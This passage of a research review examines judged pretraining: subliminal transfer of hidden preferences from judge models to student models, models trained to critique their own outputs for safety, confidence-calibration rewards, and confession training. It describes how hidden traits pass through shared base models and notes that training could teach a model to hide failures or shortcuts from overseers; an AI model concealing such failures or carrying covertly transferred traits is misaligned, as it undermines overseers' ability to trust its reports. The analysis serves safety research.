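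Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, limited the teacher to judging the student's outputs. The student, Qwen 2.5 7B, wrote five number sequences for each prompt. A second copy of the same model measured how much more probable each sequence became when that copy was told it loved an animal, such as cats. The sequences with the largest and smallest increases formed a pair for DPO. Training on these pairs raised the student's preference for cats by 5.5 points relative to a control, and swapping the labels lowered it by 7.9. The effect was weaker for pandas. In some cases, a second round of training strengthened the effect.

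Magistrali and colleagues use the same loss and the same best-against-worst selection as Tan and colleagues, but their score is artificial. They subtracted a neutral judge's score, which removed nearly everything except the hidden trait, whereas a real judge's score mostly reflects other things.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used GRPO to train students with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The students wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and the reward was the judge's whole score, which was the probability it gave to each list. Kim and Choi compared pairs of students whose judges differed only in their favourite animal. In 17 of 46 valid combinations of student, animals and type of list, they found a statistically reliable shift towards the judge's animal. The shifts were small. A typical one changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by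 about 7%, and in several cases the student's actual answers hardly changed.

Their account of the mechanism explains why the judge's origin matters. If $B$ measures how much the student prefers one animal to the other, a single training step changes it by approximately

$$\Delta B \propto \sum_{c} A(c)\, k(c)$$

where $c$ runs over the student's outputs, $A(c)$ is the advantage that the judge's score gives to an output, and $k(c)$ is how much more probable that output becomes when the student moves towards preferring the first animal. If the judge's scores have no connection with $k$, the terms tend to cancel and nothing passes. When judge and student share a base model, the outputs that a cat-loving judge favours are more likely to be the ones that a cat-loving student would write. Judges built on the other student's model had the same preferences, but they favoured different outputs, and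 Kim and Choi detected no transfer from them.

Subliminal transfer is unlikely to explain much of what Tan and colleagues' models learned, because their judges don't share a base model with the policy model. The policy model is a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2, the small judge is based on Llama 3.1, and GPT-OSS-120B, another judge, comes from a different company. The judges also reason in words before giving a verdict, whereas the hidden-trait experiments mainly used raw probabilities. A judge can pass on an open bias without a shared base model, because real documents, unlike lists of numbers, let it choose directly between opinions, tones and kinds of advice.

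The risk would be greater if each post-trained model helped to train the next, as Tan and colleagues envision. A company might post-train its base model, then use the result to judge continued pretraining of that base model. Judge and student would then share their starting weights, as in Kim and Choi's successful cases. When Kim and Choi gave judges a preference for rude, harsh or persuasive answers, some of those tendencies also appeared in the students' answers. A company could reduce the risk by using a judge from a different family, or by training the next model from new random weights.

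## Whether the model can learn to judge itself

Self-Improving Pretraining uses the judge only during training, so nothing checks what the finished model writes unless the developer runs a second model alongside it. In a later version of their paper, Tan and colleagues try to build the check into the model itself. After each continuation, the model writes a short critique and then a verdict, safe or unsafe. They call this post-thinking, in contrast to the reasoning a model does before it answers. *Post-Completion Learning for Language Models* (2025) had already used the term for the way people reflect after finishing a task, and argued that training misses an opportunity by stopping where the model's answer ends.

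### Training the writer and the critic together

The policy model's own rollouts are now the only candidates. The small Llama judge's verdicts, eight on safety and eight on quality for each rollout, still decide which two rollouts form the DPO pair. The original method makes no use of the judge's written reasons for its safety verdicts, but post-thinking turns them into training text. For each rollout in the pair, the trainer takes one of the judge's critiques that fits its overall verdict, and the policy model learns to write that critique after the rollout. The combined loss is

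$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + \omega\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}(\psi^*)$$

where $\psi^*$ stands for the judge's critiques, including the verdicts, and $\omega$ is a weight, set to 5. The first term changes what the model writes. The second is the ordinary next-token loss on the critiques, and it teaches the model what the judge would call unsafe.

The second term causes a problem as the model improves. If 95 of every 100 rollouts are safe, a model can be right 95% of the time by always outputting "safe", regardless of the text. Something close to this happened when Tan and colleagues trained on the critiques from every pair. On a validation set with equal numbers of safe and unsafe texts, the model called fewer than 10% of them unsafe throughout training. They solved this by applying the critique loss only to pairs with one safe and one unsafe rollout. The share of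 validation texts the model called unsafe then stayed close to half, and about 86% of its verdicts were correct.

The drawback of balancing is that many pairs no longer teach the model anything about judging. After 100 training steps, the judge rated roughly 60 to 80% of even the dispreferred rollouts as safe, so at most about 40% of pairs could still supply critiques.

Tan and colleagues also report that the model agreed with the Llama judge on about 89% of preferred rollouts after 100 steps. But by then the judge rated more than 95% of preferred rollouts safe, so a model that always answered "safe" would probably have agreed more often. The 86% on balanced texts is better evidence that the model learned to judge.

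### What selection adds

The average safety score was 91.1 with judged pretraining alone, 94.6 with post-thinking, and 98.2 when the model chose among eight continuations using its own verdicts. The model writes eight critiques of each continuation and keeps the continuation with the largest share of "safe" verdicts. When GPT-OSS-120B chose instead, the score was 99.4.

More detailed results help separate the change in the model from the benefit of sampling eight times. Each score is the percentage of text that GPT-OSS-120B graded as safe, and both trained models used 16 rollouts per prefix.

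| Model | Most likely continuation | Average of eight samples | Picked by own verdict | Picked by Llama judge | Picked by GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 79.2 | – | 90.2 | 94.3 |
| Judged pretraining | 92.7 | 94.4 | – | 96.8 | 99.4 |
| With post-thinking | 94.6 | 95.6 | 98.2 | 97.0 | 99.4 |

Judged pretraining scores 92.7 here and 91.1 in the main comparison. The model with post-thinking is therefore safer by 1.9 or 3.5 points before any selection, depending on which baseline is right. Averaged over eight samples, the difference is only 1.2 points. Selection then adds 2.6 points to that average.

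A developer could also get most of the benefit of selection without post-thinking by having one of the judges pick from the eight samples. With post-thinking, though, the developer doesn't have to run either judge once the model is in use.

Tan and colleagues report improvements over the original model of 17.7% without selection and 21.3% with it. These are percentage points, and the relative improvements are about 23% and 28%. However, the 18.5% gain they report from judged pretraining alone is a relative improvement, so a reader who compared it with the 17.7% would wrongly conclude that post-thinking had made the model less safe.

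Selection also takes a lot of computation, since eight critiques for each of eight continuations makes 64 critiques. In the mathematics experiments, a typical critique was 84 tokens long. If safety critiques were about as long, choosing one 128-token continuation would mean generating about 6,400 tokens, 50 times the length of the continuation itself. It would take less computation to write one continuation and one critique, and to try again or block the text if the verdict is "unsafe". Tan and colleagues suggest this use but don't report how well it works.

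### Harmful requests

The harmful requests in XSTest leave the most room for improvement. The original model's most likely continuation was safe for 39.5% of them. Judged pretraining raised this to 52.5% in the detailed results, and post-thinking raised it to 69.5%. When the model chose among its continuations using its own verdicts, 88.5% of its choices were safe, compared with 97% when GPT-OSS-120B chose from the same model's continuations. Averaged over eight samples, however, the post-thinking model's continuations were safe 65.2% of the time, compared with 60.9% for judged pretraining, so the safety gain from post-thinking is probably smaller than the 17-point gap between their most likely continuations suggests.

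Tan and colleagues think that learning to critique also makes the continuations safer. They varied the critique loss in an ablation with four rollouts per prefix and tested each model on the harmful requests, but the results don't support this view.

| Critique loss | Most likely continuation (% safe) | Average of eight samples | Picked by own verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5 | 52.0 | 47.5 |
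| Verdict only, weight 5 | 60.0 | 51.1 | 70.0 |
| Full critique, weight 2 | 56.0 | 47.2 | 71.5 |
| Full critique, weight 5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 73.5 |

XSTest has only 200 harmful requests, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Learning to critique made the model clearly better at choosing between continuations, but there is no sign that it made the model's own continuations safer. The gains in the 16-rollout run might have come from other changes, such as the larger number of verdicts on each rollout. A matching run with 16 rollouts and no critique loss would help settle this.

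The reasoning in the critique may not matter much either, since training on the verdict alone did almost as well as training on the full critique. This is encouraging for the one-word verdicts that Li, Tang and colleagues insert into pretraining text.

Post-thinking slightly reduced quality before selection. The win rate against the original model fell from 73.6% to 71.3% on ordinary text and from 77.7% to 73.8% after unsafe openings, while the average on standard tests barely changed (49.1 to 48.9). When the model picked from eight samples, the win rates rose to 77.9% and 81.9%. Tan and colleagues conclude that the verdicts help select for quality as well as safety. But small models often repeat themselves when they always take the most likely token, so a random sample might already have been better written. Tan and colleagues don't report the win rate for a random sample.

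### Confidence instead of factuality

Tan and colleagues haven't tested whether post-thinking reduces hallucination. The nearest evidence comes from an experiment on confidence, which uses a model that had already been post-trained, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. They trained it with reinforcement learning on mathematics questions. After each solution, the model wrote a critique and then a number $c$ between 0 and 1, its confidence that the answer was correct. The reward for this part was

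$$R = 1 - (c - r)^2$$

where $r$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The best strategy is to give an honest probability. A model that is right 70% of the time on some kind of question earns 0.79 on average by giving 0.7, and only 0.70 by giving 1. The solution had its own separate reward for being correct.

The results below are averages over four mathematics tests and GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

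| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Accuracy when confidence is at least 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 65.0 | 0.67 | 67.6 |
| Trained for correct answers only | 78.0 | 0.61 | 78.6 |
| Trained for correct answers and confidence | 79.1 | 0.84 | 82.8 |

Training only for correct answers made the model's confidence less informative, in line with Kalai and colleagues' argument that rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing. Adding the confidence reward more than reversed this without lowering average accuracy. The comparison favours post-thinking somewhat, because the other two models weren't trained to state their confidence and did so only when prompted.

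In one example, the model was told that nine of Haley's trees died in a typhoon and asked how many more trees died than survived. The question can't be answered without knowing how many trees she had. The model answered 9 by assuming that all of them had died, but its critique identified this assumption and gave the answer a probability of 0.1. None of the training questions were unanswerable like this one.

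Something similar might work for invented birthdays. A model that spreads its probability over the whole year has, in principle, the information it needs to report low confidence. Misconceptions would be harder to catch. If the model assigns high probability to the claim that antibiotics kill viruses, its critique will probably repeat the error. This already happens in mathematics, where a model that checks its answer by solving the problem again can make the same mistake twice. Critiques there work best when they substitute the answer back into the problem. Most facts can't be checked this way, so the model would have to rely on its memory or on an outside source.

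### Confessions

Tan and colleagues briefly summarise a related experiment on OpenAI's GPT-5. Joglekar and colleagues (2025) trained the model to follow its answer with a confession, an account of where it had failed to do what it was supposed to do. As in the confidence experiment, the reward for the self-report is separate from the reward for the answer. If admitting a failure lowered the reward for the answer, training would favour hiding failures.

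The safety version of post-thinking is less demanding than confessions. The model learns to imitate another model's judgment of a text that anyone can read, whereas a confession could reveal a shortcut that isn't visible in the answer. That also makes confessions harder to check, because the trainer needs a way to find out whether the model took the shortcut.

### Mistakes learned from the judge

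The post-thinking model chose safer continuations than the judge it was trained to imitate, scoring 98.2 against 97.0 overall and 88.5 against 76.5 on XSTest's harmful requests. If the judge makes random mistakes, a model trained on thousands of its critiques can learn the general pattern without reproducing those mistakes, and averaging eight verdicts removes more of the noise. Unlike the safety judge, the model also has the prefix in its input when it writes a critique.

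Consistent mistakes by the judge, however, can affect both the model's replies and its verdicts on them. If the judge passes "Yes, and do it tonight" as safe because it can't tell that the prefix describes a plan to hurt the dog, the DPO loss may make that reply more probable, and the critique loss can train the model to call it safe. When a user later types something similar, the model is likely to write an unsafe reply and also judge it safe. Choosing from eight samples could even make things worse, because this reply might get eight "safe" verdicts while a blunt but harmless one gets only six or seven.

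*Multimodal Safety Evaluation Should Measure Controllability Beyond Classification* (2026) objects that judge models in general can have blind spots and that nobody can verify that they identify harm correctly. The second objection is too strong, since people can label a sample of texts and compare their labels with the judge's. But the critic's agreement with its teacher can't replace that comparison, because both may be wrong about the same texts.

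A stronger judge won't necessarily produce a better critic. Tan and colleagues trained a model with each judge, using four rollouts and no balancing. On the harmful requests, the model's own picks were safe 59% of the time after training with GPT-OSS-120B and 68.5% after training with the small Llama judge.

Rewarding the model based on its own verdicts, with no outside judge, would be even riskier. *What Is Missing* (2026) compares a frozen judge with one that changes as the model trains, and suggests that the changing judge may give unstable feedback. A safety judge that drifted towards always answering "safe" would stop penalising unsafe text.

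For mathematics, Tan and colleagues found a way to correct the critic without a judge, by rewarding the model when its verdict on a solution matched the result of a program that checked the answer. After this training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved an average of 52.3% of the problems in one test, and 60.9% when it used its own verdicts to choose among eight solutions. On the science questions, however, its verdicts were right only 51.8% of the time, which is about chance. No program can check whether a reply to an angry neighbour is safe, so correcting the critic there would require people to label replies, including the kinds that the judge tends to get wrong.
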